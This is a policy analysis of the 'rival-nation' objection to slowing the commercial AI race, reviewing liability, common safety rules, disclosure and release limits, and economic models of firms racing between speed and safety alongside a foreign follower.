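# Slowing the commercial AI race without losing national position: liability, common safety rules, antitrust allowances, disclosure and release limits

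## The objection that the rival nation would win

Commercial racing in artificial intelligence (AI) is competition between companies to develop or release stronger models first, at the expense of safety work. The leading companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the United States, are called frontier developers because they train the most capable models of their time. Lawmakers, researchers and some of the companies have proposed slowing the race through laws or agreements between firms. Critics usually respond with the rival-nation objection, which holds that a country that slows its own AI companies lets a rival country overtake it. In American debate, the rival is nearly always China.

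AI firms compete for revenue, users and investment, while states compete for military strength, good intelligence and influence abroad. If OpenAI ships a product a month after Google, OpenAI loses some sales but the United States loses nothing. But delaying every American firm by a month could hurt the United States, because both contests depend on the same few companies. Current and expected sales pay for the chips and researchers behind the next model, and government agencies use models closely related to the ones customers use. A law aimed at the commercial race can therefore unintentionally weaken the country's position.

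Proposals to slow commercial racing mostly come down to five measures:

- Safety rules for every seller in a market set conditions, such as testing, that a model must meet before anyone offers it there. Such market-access rules apply wherever the maker has its headquarters, so a Chinese firm selling in France faces the same demands as a French one.
- Liability makes a developer pay for the harm its models cause, and compulsory insurance makes sure the money exists. Premiums also put a price on risky conduct before any harm occurs, provided that insurers can tell careful developers from careless ones.
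- Safety agreements among firms are promises between competitors, for instance to hold back a dangerous capability until all of them have safeguards for it. Antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors, so these proposals often come with a request for a legal allowance.
- Disclosure duties oblige developers to report their safety tests, their precautions and their accidents. A firm under such a duty may still go ahead, and the pressure comes from the customers, regulators and journalists who read the reports.
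- Limits on product releases delay or restrict the sale of a finished model. The company may keep using the model internally and may continue its capability research, the work that makes models stronger.

### Four premises

The rival-nation objection sounds like a single claim, but it needs four, and all four must hold for the measure in question:

1. The measure slows domestic firms.
2. It does not slow the rival's firms.
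3. The lead, meaning the number of months by which the country's best models are ahead, is small enough to lose.
4. Losing it harms the nation.

The first three are related by simple arithmetic. Let the lead be L months, and suppose a measure delays domestic firms by d months and the rival's firms by r months. The new lead is L − d + r, and the rival overtakes only if d − r is larger than L. If the lead is eight months, a rule that delays only domestic firms by three months reduces it to five. If the rule also delays the rival's firms by two months, the lead is seven. This assumes a one-time delay. A rule that slowed domestic progress by a tenth would shrink the lead by 1.2 months every year, and would eliminate an eight-month lead in a little under seven years if nothing else changed. People who raise the objection publicly rarely specify which kind of delay they mean.

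The objection fails against a measure if any of its four premises is false for that measure. A market-access rule raises r because it also binds foreign firms, but only those that want to sell in that market. It would not affect a Chinese developer with only Chinese customers. A disclosure duty may take so little time that d stays near zero. A release limit applies to products but not research, so customers may wait months while the laboratory loses very little.

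A government with a secure lead can also choose to give up part of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something close to this in a September 2026 essay calling for pacing, which means deliberately advancing AI more slowly than possible without stopping. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises the essay as saying that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei thus accepts most of the objection and uses it to set a limit on slowing down.

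Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he disputes the fourth premise. He argues that the country with the best model at mathematics may not be the one with AI in the most factories and hospitals. In his view, a lead matters only where it changes what one side can do to the other, as it would with a system whose cyberattacks the other side can neither detect nor recover from. He concedes a good deal with this example, since a frontier developer could plausibly deliver a lead in cyber capability. A very large lead may also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or American interests if it believed that US firms were close to AI of general human ability.

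### Who presses the objection

Technology companies used the argument well before the current AI boom. In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology firms, traced its spread through fights over antitrust and privacy law. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing included the claim that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 an industry lobby group published a white paper on the national security risks of antitrust bills, and former senior defence officials followed with a similar letter. Politico later found that all twelve signatories had ties to organisations linked to or funded by the big technology firms. The companies' interest in the argument is a reason to ask for evidence, though it does not make the argument wrong.

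AI developers made the same case in March 2025, when the US government asked for advice on its AI plans. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects the submissions. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and wrote that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Even Anthropic, which presents itself as the cautious developer, backed the aim of maintaining American "dominance" and urged the government to remove procedural barriers to rapid deployment.

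The most persistent advocate of this objection in Washington is David Sacks, a technology investor who served as President Trump's AI adviser and now co-chairs the President's science council. In January 2026 he called AI pessimism a "self-inflicted injury", Fortune (2026) reported from Davos. In June he warned that overregulation could erase the United States' lead over China, which he put at only six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). In July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which within a day topped a leaderboard for front-end coding, ahead of the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI (TNW, 2026). Sacks blamed blocked data centres, state regulation and the push for federal approval of models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, adding that the rest of the world "won't play by our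 rules" (Axios, 2026, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*).

Kimi K3 is good evidence that the lead is small, at least in some kinds of work, but it gives little reason to think that regulation shrank the lead. Federal pre-approval was still a proposal when the model came out, so it cannot have slowed anyone.

President Trump raised this objection in September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown and the heads of other AI companies agreed. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted "some guardrails" but called losing the edge over China a national security threat. Trump then wrote on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that China would gain most from a slowdown, according to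 *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (2026).

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, fears that Amodei's plan would lose the United States the loyalty of the world's developers. The plan would put inspectors inside laboratories, require tests before release and make an owner answerable for every model. Leavy points out that open weights, a model's numerical parameters published for anyone to download and run, cannot meet these terms. He writes that China already leads in open weights, and that people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months. A measure could drive developers away without shrinking the American lead in capability, so counting that lead in months would not capture the loss.

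### Do leads last, and does deregulation buy speed?

Early replies to the objection assumed that the United States had a comfortable lead. In 2023 the newsletter Navigating AI Risks argued that the country was far enough ahead to set up guardrails even if they stifled innovation, and that American chip controls would almost certainly keep China behind. That argument has since weakened. In May 2026 a Commerce Department analysis put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*.

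"Mutually Assured Deregulation", an August 2025 paper by Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, gives a more ambitious reply. Abiri uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that every month of extra speed does more for national security than oversight could do by reducing risk. He argues that this is true only if a burst of speed produces a durable lead, oversight delays development enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than hasty development destroys. He rejects all three claims. The paper's title refers to governments dropping their safeguards for fear of each other, which leaves both less safe.

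Abiri's evidence on how durable a lead is comes mainly from Stanford's 2025 AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between answers from two unnamed models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had roughly ten times China's computing capacity for AI and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the convergence to falling costs, openly published models and researchers who change employers.

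These figures are weaker evidence than he wants them to be. When both countries' best models approach full marks on a test, the gap between their scores must shrink, however far apart the laboratories are. A percentage gap on a leaderboard also cannot be converted into months. Sixteen months after the Arena gap had shrunk to 1.7%, Sacks still put the American lead at six to nine months, though he has every reason to stress how thin it is. Any particular American advantage does seem to vanish within a year or so, but American firms have kept producing new ones, and the objection is about this continually renewed lead.

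Short leads also strengthen the premise that the lead is small enough to lose. Abiri answers that a few months' advantage is not worth a permanent risk, but he admits that the bargain might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits. Some strategists expect such benefits, and he cites a 2018 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, on advantages that compound until no rival can catch up. His material on diffusion is more useful against the premise that the rival keeps its speed. Cheaper methods, open models and travelling researchers help a follower reach what the leader has already done. To the extent that Chinese firms depend on these, slower American progress leaves them less to copy, and r rises even though no rule binds them.

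Abiri's second claim, that deregulation does not speed innovation, draws on a mixed collection of cases:

| Abiri's evidence | What he reports | Difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|
| US drug approval | Median review time fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to 9.9 months under later rules | Compares one regulated process with a slower one |
| British test scheme for financial products | Authorisation took 40% less time than usual | Same problem, and the regulator chose which firms took part |
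| IBM's data standards | Clearing outside data for use took 58% less time | A company's account of its own practice, not of a legal duty |
| Investor survey | 57% named regulatory clarity as the main spur to growth | The question concerned digital assets, not AI |
| Environmental rules | A review of 58 studies found that they tend to spur innovation | Effects build over years, while the AI lead is a matter of months |

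The drug figures also support the objection. A 9.9-month review would use up the entire lead Sacks describes if it delayed research as well as sales. Abiri's only example of a rule delaying an AI product comes from China, where Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot waited about six months for a mandatory security assessment. He uses it to show that China regulates too, which is a fair point against the picture of an unrestrained rival, but it also shows that a pre-release rule can delay a product by months. He also concedes that badly designed law does harm, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 American banking reform, which he says raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

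These points support Abiri's conclusion that how a government regulates matters more than whether it does. They do not establish the stronger claim that lifting rules would leave the speed of frontier AI unchanged. If Abiri is right, the objection cannot defeat regulation in general, and its force against a particular measure depends on how much delay that measure causes.

### The objection outside the United States

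A country with no frontier developer has no lead to lose, and its market-access rules apply almost only to foreign developers. Its officials worry instead that the best models will arrive late or not at all, and that investors and start-ups will go elsewhere. Much of Europe is in this position. The European Parliament agreed in May 2026 to weaken and delay the EU's AI rules. Axios notes that Europe was eager at the time for access to the most advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Officials in this position fear depending on suppliers who can choose not to sell there, and a small country has more reason to fear this than a market the size of the EU.

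*Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese state media described the American slowdown proposals as a strategy to contain China in the same days that Trump was calling them a gift to Beijing. The two descriptions cannot both be right about who would gain.

### Kinds of evidence

Formal models describe mathematically how firms or states choose between speed and safety. They show what follows from stated assumptions and can reveal that a rule has an unexpected effect, but they can't show whether the assumptions fit real companies. In experiments, researchers put people in a simulated race, usually with small stakes, and record what they do. The size of the lead has to be measured, but outsiders can test only the AI models that a company lets them see.

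Statutes and court records show whom a measure can reach, including whether an American judgment can be enforced against a developer with no assets outside China. They are less useful for predicting how developers will respond. The best evidence for that is whether firms facing a new rule delayed a product, left the market or carried on as before, though other causes always affect those choices too. Studies of medicines, aviation or banking cover decades and many firms, so they can isolate a rule's effect far better than anything yet available for AI. But in those industries, an eight-month delay seldom decided which country led.

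## Models of a race between firms

A firm that slows down alone falls behind its competitors. A common rule, meaning a limit or duty that binds every competing firm, lets them all slow down and keep their places. Economists have modeled how much difference this makes. Most of their models include firms but no rival country. They are a good place to start because if a common rule achieved little even when every competitor had to obey it, there would be no reason to risk a national lead for one.

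### Cutting corners to finish first

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so more precautions make a team less likely to win. When μ is large, skill matters more than corner-cutting. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

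Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. The teams stop cutting when the expected gain equals the expected loss, at s = μ/(en). This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), that is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity lowers the five-team probability to 60%.

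In this model, a rule requiring full safety from every team would prevent disaster without changing any team's chance of winning, because each team would subtract the same number from its capability and the ranking would stay the same. But the model does not include time. Safety can lower a team's rank but never slows the industry, so the model cannot be used to estimate how long a rule would delay anyone.

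Armstrong and colleagues also found that information makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with full enmity and μ = 2, their formulas give a probability of disaster of zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. If this held for real companies, it would count against disclosure duties.

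Governments can also act on the price of compute, the computing power developers buy. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that each split their compute between performance, which wins the race, and safety. The effect of the price depends on α, which is how strongly safety responds to compute, β, which is the same for performance, and θ, which is how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If a developer doubles its spending on both, the odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). More expensive compute therefore makes identical developers safer only if θ is greater than α/β. If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1.

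A tax on chips would bind every firm equally and could still increase the danger if θ were low. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that there is far less research on how safety responds to compute than on how performance does. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its competitors drop out of contention and it is free to be careful. A moderate subsidy can increase the danger, even when it goes to the somewhat more cautious firm, because the other firm neglects safety to keep up. Jensen and colleagues checked these results numerically at many points but did not prove them. The result for large subsidies also weakens if developers want powerful AI even when no one is competing with them.

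### A prize for one and a danger for all

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026), models the race over time to examine how much faster competing laboratories go than they would under a common rule. Each laboratory divides its chips among serving customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, 45% of compute goes to serving customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research.

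The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the takeoff lasts 18 months. Because compute doubles every six months whatever the laboratory does, halving the research share from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff only to 22.1 months.

The danger is a catastrophic failure or a loss of human control. A powerful model adds danger every month it is in use, and so does each step up in capability, because nobody yet knows the new model's properties. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both. A year of safety research at the 5% share cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. A slower laboratory therefore knows more when it reaches each stage, but it also spends longer there. In Gan's main case, the extra knowledge outweighs the extra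 exposure. If safety knowledge did not grow with time, delay would only add danger, and neither the laboratories nor a regulator would want it.

A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of every laboratory. If there is no catastrophe, one laboratory wins a commercial prize, and finishing early improves its odds. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much the market rewards being early. At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-year head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A laboratory one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

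### When a laboratory accepts one more month

Gan's main result is a condition for slowing down. Let V be the value of a month: the amount by which one more month of delay reduces cumulative hazard, which is the danger added up over the whole takeoff. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% probability of catastrophe, and a V of 1% takes 0.01 off that total. Let N be the number of laboratories, r the monthly rate at which they discount later profits, and π the prize's share of the industry's value at the end. A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if

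V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The condition comes from comparing what one laboratory gains and loses by delaying alone. Each laboratory produces 1/N of the industry's hazard, so its delay removes only V/N. It loses r because its profits arrive later, and another κ(N − 1)π/N because its odds of winning the prize fall. Multiplying each term by N gives the condition.

With three laboratories, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the first term is 3 × 0.25% = 0.75% and the second is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5%. They add up to about 8.3% a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule, which is only r, or 0.25%. The common rule lowers the hurdle because everyone finishes at the same time, so delay doesn't lower anyone's odds of winning, and because the rule counts all of the hazard instead of a third of it. One more month of delay by all three laboratories would lower a 75% probability of catastrophe by about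 two percentage points, which at the racing speed is only just enough to make a month worth accepting.

The table shows where the laboratories end up. The two middle rows remove one cause of the race at a time.

| Situation | Hurdle for one more month | Compute on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
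| They race, but each counts all the hazard its own research adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates, and Gan reports the other figures directly.)

Perfect liability between the laboratories would achieve roughly the result in the second row. It would remove much of the danger but still leave a race for the prize. Real liability rules could hardly do as well, because a court cannot collect damages after a catastrophe that has destroyed the defendant.

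The share of the race that the prize explains depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap between 75% and 6%. If Gan first makes each laboratory count its full hazard, removing the prize then closes only 39% of the gap. The average of the two estimates is 65%. The two causes multiply each other, because a laboratory that counts only a third of the hazard gives every private gain from speed three times as much weight relative to that hazard.

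The 18 months and the 50% research share are inputs. Gan chose κ so that racing laboratories would pick exactly that share. The model therefore cannot show that real laboratories race because of a prize. It shows that if they do go this fast despite so much danger, impatience and shared hazard fall well short of explaining it, since together they supply a hurdle of only 0.75%. The 69 months is a result. It is the best choice for the laboratories themselves, because the common rule in the model maximises their joint payoff and leaves out everyone else's. Counting the public's losses in a catastrophe would favour more caution, and counting the benefits of better AI sooner would favour less.

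No government is likely to impose a delay of 51 months. Gan also calculated the best common rule that delays the finish by at most 12 months. That rule puts 7.7% of compute into capability research, takes 30 months and leaves a 47% probability of catastrophe, achieving about two fifths of the full improvement. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), uses a 12-month limit of this kind to represent a rival who could overtake. Even a 12-month delay is longer than the eight-month American lead that the Commerce Department estimated in May 2026.

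### One firm's restraint

A single cautious laboratory reduces the risk far less than a common rule does. If one of the three laboratories drops to the common rule's research share of 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction achieved when the same limit binds all three. The shortfall is similar with a milder limit of 10%. One laboratory adopting it alone brings the risk down to 68%, while a common rule would bring it down to 52%.

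Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda of the University of Chicago, who built another model in 2026, are more hopeful about restraint by one firm. They told UChicago Harris (2026), their school's news service, that competitors should slow down too if one company can convincingly commit to moving cautiously. In Gan's model the response depends on the size of the prize. When N laboratories are about level and one slows down slightly, the others follow only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value that each of them keeps without winning. For three laboratories the threshold is three times, exactly the ratio Gan assumes, so a small act of restraint gets no response. For five it is fifteen times, and with a smaller prize the others would speed up. One firm's restraint is therefore more likely to slow its rivals in an industry of two or three firms than in a crowded one.

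Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge by all three laboratories to adopt the common speed would fail, since each could gain by accelerating again. This conclusion assumes that each laboratory picks one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff, so none can respond to a broken pledge as real companies can.

### More safety work at the same speed

Many proposals would require laboratories to do more safety work and leave their speed alone. Gan tests this by raising every laboratory's safety share while the race continues:

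| Safety share | Racing laboratories' research share | Risk while racing | Risk under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Extra safety knowledge lowers the danger but speeds up the race. It leaves less hazard for a further month of delay to remove, so V drops below the hurdle and the laboratories speed up until V reaches the hurdle again. Something similar happens if safety research becomes more productive, and the faster race then cancels 26% to 34% of the improvement.

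The last row of the table also shows a weakness in the model. Laboratories there put 25% of their compute into safety and 75% into capability research, which leaves none for customers. They lose nothing by doing this because Gan leaves customer revenue out of their payoff. A real company with investors and subscribers could not do the same, so the model probably exaggerates how much such a company would accelerate.

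A regulator could also block this route. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that the law could reserve at least 70% of a company's compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results the company publishes, which would leave at most 5% for capability research. In Gan's model, if every firm limits its research share to 5%, the risk falls to 40% even with no extra safety work.

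Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord leaves each company free to choose its research share, so in the model the racing hurdle stays at 8.3% and the race does not slow. The audits could still reduce the danger by increasing safety work, within the limits shown in the table. Turning the Accord into law would make the audits compulsory but would not change the incentive to hurry.

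This conclusion is convincing within the model's scope, but the model leaves out whether the audits would catch a dangerous system. If an auditor's findings could stop a training run, the audit would limit speed, and the conclusion would no longer apply.

### The number of competitors

In both 2026 models, adding firms makes the race more dangerous. In Gan's main case, two laboratories put 11% of compute into capability research, takeoff takes about 28 months, and the risk of catastrophe is 53%. With four or five laboratories, the research share rises to its 95% ceiling, takeoff shortens to 14.6 months, and the risk rises to 81%. Each added laboratory gives the others one more competitor to take the prize from and reduces the share of the hazard that each counts as its own.

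*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from different assumptions. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In this model, the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and dividing it among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. In Gan's model, each new laboratory brings its own compute. Gan also tried a version in which each laboratory adds its own hazard instead of taking a share of a fixed total. Individual laboratories may then slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case from one laboratory to five, so the claim about risk is more robust than the claim about speed.

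Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A firm that quits would still suffer if another firm caused a catastrophe, so it stays in for the chance of winning. This would explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions on developing it. Even a firm that cares only about profit would benefit from a rule that binds its competitors.

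Below the critical size, giving firms more resources lowers the risk because some of the money goes into safety, but above it, more resources raise the risk. Like Jensen and colleagues, they find that making compute scarce for everyone can backfire. As common rules, limits on inputs seem much less reliable than limits on speed.

### Hidden models

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance their capability, from 0 to a maximum of 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

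The outcome depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), two level firms cannot sustain a safe pace. Going faster than safety knowledge gains 1 − g in capability per unit of time, and the extra profit outweighs the danger even if both firms do it.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria. A firm that expects its rival to pace will pace, and a firm that expects a race will race.
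- Above (1 − g)α, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm gains by slowing down at least briefly even against a rival that never does.

In one example α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9 both firms would be better off pacing. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, against 0.3448 if it races from the beginning, and this small difference is enough to keep the race going.

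When the hazard is low, a common rule would have to be enforced continually, because each firm would gain by breaking away. In the middle range, the rule would mainly have to give each firm confidence that the other will comply, since complying is then in its own interest. This is more encouraging than Gan's conclusion about pledges, because the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to cheating. In the middle range, they keep their promises if a breach would set off a permanent race.

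That threat works only if the firms notice a breach in time. To model this, Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between building a model internally and releasing it. A firm that cheats can race for the whole lag before its rival finds out, gaining a lead equal to the lag multiplied by 1 − g. If the lag is six months and g is one half, the lead is worth three months of work at full speed. As long as the maximum danger is low enough, firms can sustain pacing in the middle range only if the lag is below a certain length. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag by placing outside evaluators, such as the independent AI testing group METR, inside the companies.

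Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite, that information adds to the danger. In their model, teams choose once and can use what they know only to decide how much risk to take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can use information to detect cheating and respond. AI companies release products repeatedly and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide, particularly if the companies have already agreed to hold back. Without an agreement, news that a rival is close could still make a company hurry.

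### How far to trust the numbers

Gan's most striking inputs, the 18-month takeoff, the 75% risk and the three companies, come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and stressed that it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. The research share, the size of the prize and the pace of compute growth are Gan's own assumptions. Nobody has estimated κ from the behaviour of real companies.

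Gan reworked the results for a 25% risk at full speed. The racing hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, about seven times the common rule's. The fall is partly due to the method, because Gan again assumes that laboratories put half their compute into research, and a smaller prize is enough to explain that share when the risk is lower. A common rule then lowers the risk from 25% to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The prize also matters less. Removing the prize first closes 69% of the gap, and the average over the two orders is 44%.

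The calibration fails below a risk of about 11.8%, because impatience and shared hazard alone would push laboratories past the 50% research share, even with no prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, which are below this limit, although those answers do not assume a full-speed takeoff. The case for a common rule is weaker at these levels but remains. At a 5% risk, the value of a month is 0.31% at the racing speed, slightly above the 0.25% that would justify a joint delay.

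The length of the takeoff affects the results less. If the takeoff would last 36 months at full speed, the best common rule stretches it to 84 months and cuts the risk to 4%. With a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes laboratories settle on a 50% research share. If κ stays at 0.075, they race at the 95% ceiling.

The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. The models differ on whether firms can restrain themselves, but in most of them a limit on speed that binds every firm can reduce the danger more than one firm's caution can. Gan's common rule, however, covers every laboratory only because the model contains no foreign ones. In the same model, the race would also slow to the coordinated pace if all laboratories published their capability findings at once, since none could get ahead, but in practice foreign companies could read the findings too.

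## Models that add a foreign rival

A common rule under American law can slow Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together, but a Chinese developer with no American customers can carry on at full speed. Whether the rule still reduces danger depends on how fast that developer would go once the American companies slowed down, and on how dangerous its work is.

### Spending a lead

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps. First, frontier developers would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. The rival-nation objection applies to the second step. In a passage quoted by Bauschard, Amodei warns that Chinese projects would run the risks American companies are trying to prevent, and that even if they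 avoided disaster, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore limits pacing to the size of the lead.

A simple calculation shows how quickly a slowdown would use up that lead. Let L be the lead in months of full-speed work, and suppose each country completes one month of that work per calendar month unless slowed. If the leader slows by a fraction s, the follower has less to learn from it and slows by ds. The lead then shrinks by s(1 − d) months per calendar month and lasts L/(s(1 − d)) months. The table, which is the author's own arithmetic, uses a lead of eight months, close to the Commerce Department's May 2026 estimate.

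| Leader slows by | Months until the lead is gone if the follower keeps its speed (d = 0) | Months if the follower slows half as much (d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 160 |
| 25% | 32 | 64 |
| 50% | 16 | 32 |
| 100% (a full stop) | 8 | 16 |

A gentler slowdown lasts longer but gains no more time in total. If the follower keeps its speed (d = 0), American laboratories that slow by 25% lose a quarter of a month every month for 32 months, which adds up to eight months. A full stop reaches the same total in eight months. Amodei's limit is therefore exactly right when d = 0. Otherwise the total delay is L/(1 − d), or 16 months when d is 0.5.

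Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, which he thinks would greatly reduce the risk. With an eight-month lead, American pacing alone could provide one year only if d were at least a third, and two years only if d were at least two thirds. An understanding with China, his third step, would have to make up any shortfall. Both figures are based on using the whole lead. A government that wanted to keep three months in reserve could use only five, before counting any slowdown in China.

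These results depend heavily on the assumption that Chinese and American laboratories progress equally fast at full speed. If Chinese laboratories were 10% slower, a 25% American slowdown would take 53 months to erase the lead instead of 32. If they were 10% faster, it would take 23 months, and even without a slowdown the lead would disappear in under seven years.

The outcome also depends on whether the race has a finish. In Gan's model, takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed. A leader eight months ahead that slows by 25% would finish in 24 months, while a follower at full speed would need 26. With d = 0, the leader loses that race only if it slows by more than about 31%.

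### What the follower learns from the leader

The value of d is harder to guess. The AI Futures Project argues that domestic pacing would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. *America First*, a 2026 newsletter essay, suggests that if Chinese progress depends closely enough on American progress, the United States could slow AI progress worldwide without a treaty. The essay describes this as speculation.

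*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the idea by adding a foreign follower to the same takeoff. The follower starts six months behind, and its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's pace at the same capability and date. It also closes 10.6% of the capability gap every month by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

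If the leader halts, the follower can still learn from the leader's existing work. This diffusion slows only as the gap closes, so the follower makes the last of its gains mostly through its own research. Let u be the follower's rate of progress from diffusion divided by its rate of progress from its own research at the moment of the halt. If its own research speed is constant, the leader stays ahead for its original lead multiplied by (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u. The multiplier is 1 when the follower learns nothing from the leader, and about 2 when u is 3.9. In the full model, where research accelerates, a six-month lead lasts 12 months after a halt.

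A constant d leaves out this gradual fading. With d at 0.81, the simple formula implies that a six-month lead would last almost 32 months under a full stop. Gan's 12 months corresponds to an average d of only 0.5. Gan also assumed the 12 months, taking it from the AI Futures Project and working backwards to the 81%. If the lead were eight months and the catch-up time still 12, the average d would be a third. A full stop would then gain a year, the low end of what Amodei hopes for.

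In the constant-speed version of the model, a leader that slows down never falls behind if it still advances at least as fast as the follower's own research, though its lead may shrink. If the leader advances at speed v, the follower's own research advances at speed a, and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month, the gap moves towards (v − a)/δ. When v equals a, the leader stays ahead but the gap shrinks towards zero.

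### Domestic rules that raise global risk

Gan found that a 0.06% research share was best for American laboratories alone. If a foreign follower is also racing, that share would let it overtake the leader after about 13.6 months. The smallest constant share that keeps the leader ahead until it finishes is 0.85%.

The table gives Gan's estimates of the probability that either country causes a catastrophe. The follower races throughout, and its safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's does at full speed. In the first three columns of figures, the danger ends everywhere when one country completes the takeoff. In the last column, each country's danger lasts until that country completes it.

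| Rule for the leader | Global risk | From the leader | From the follower | Global risk if both run to completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full-speed race) | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
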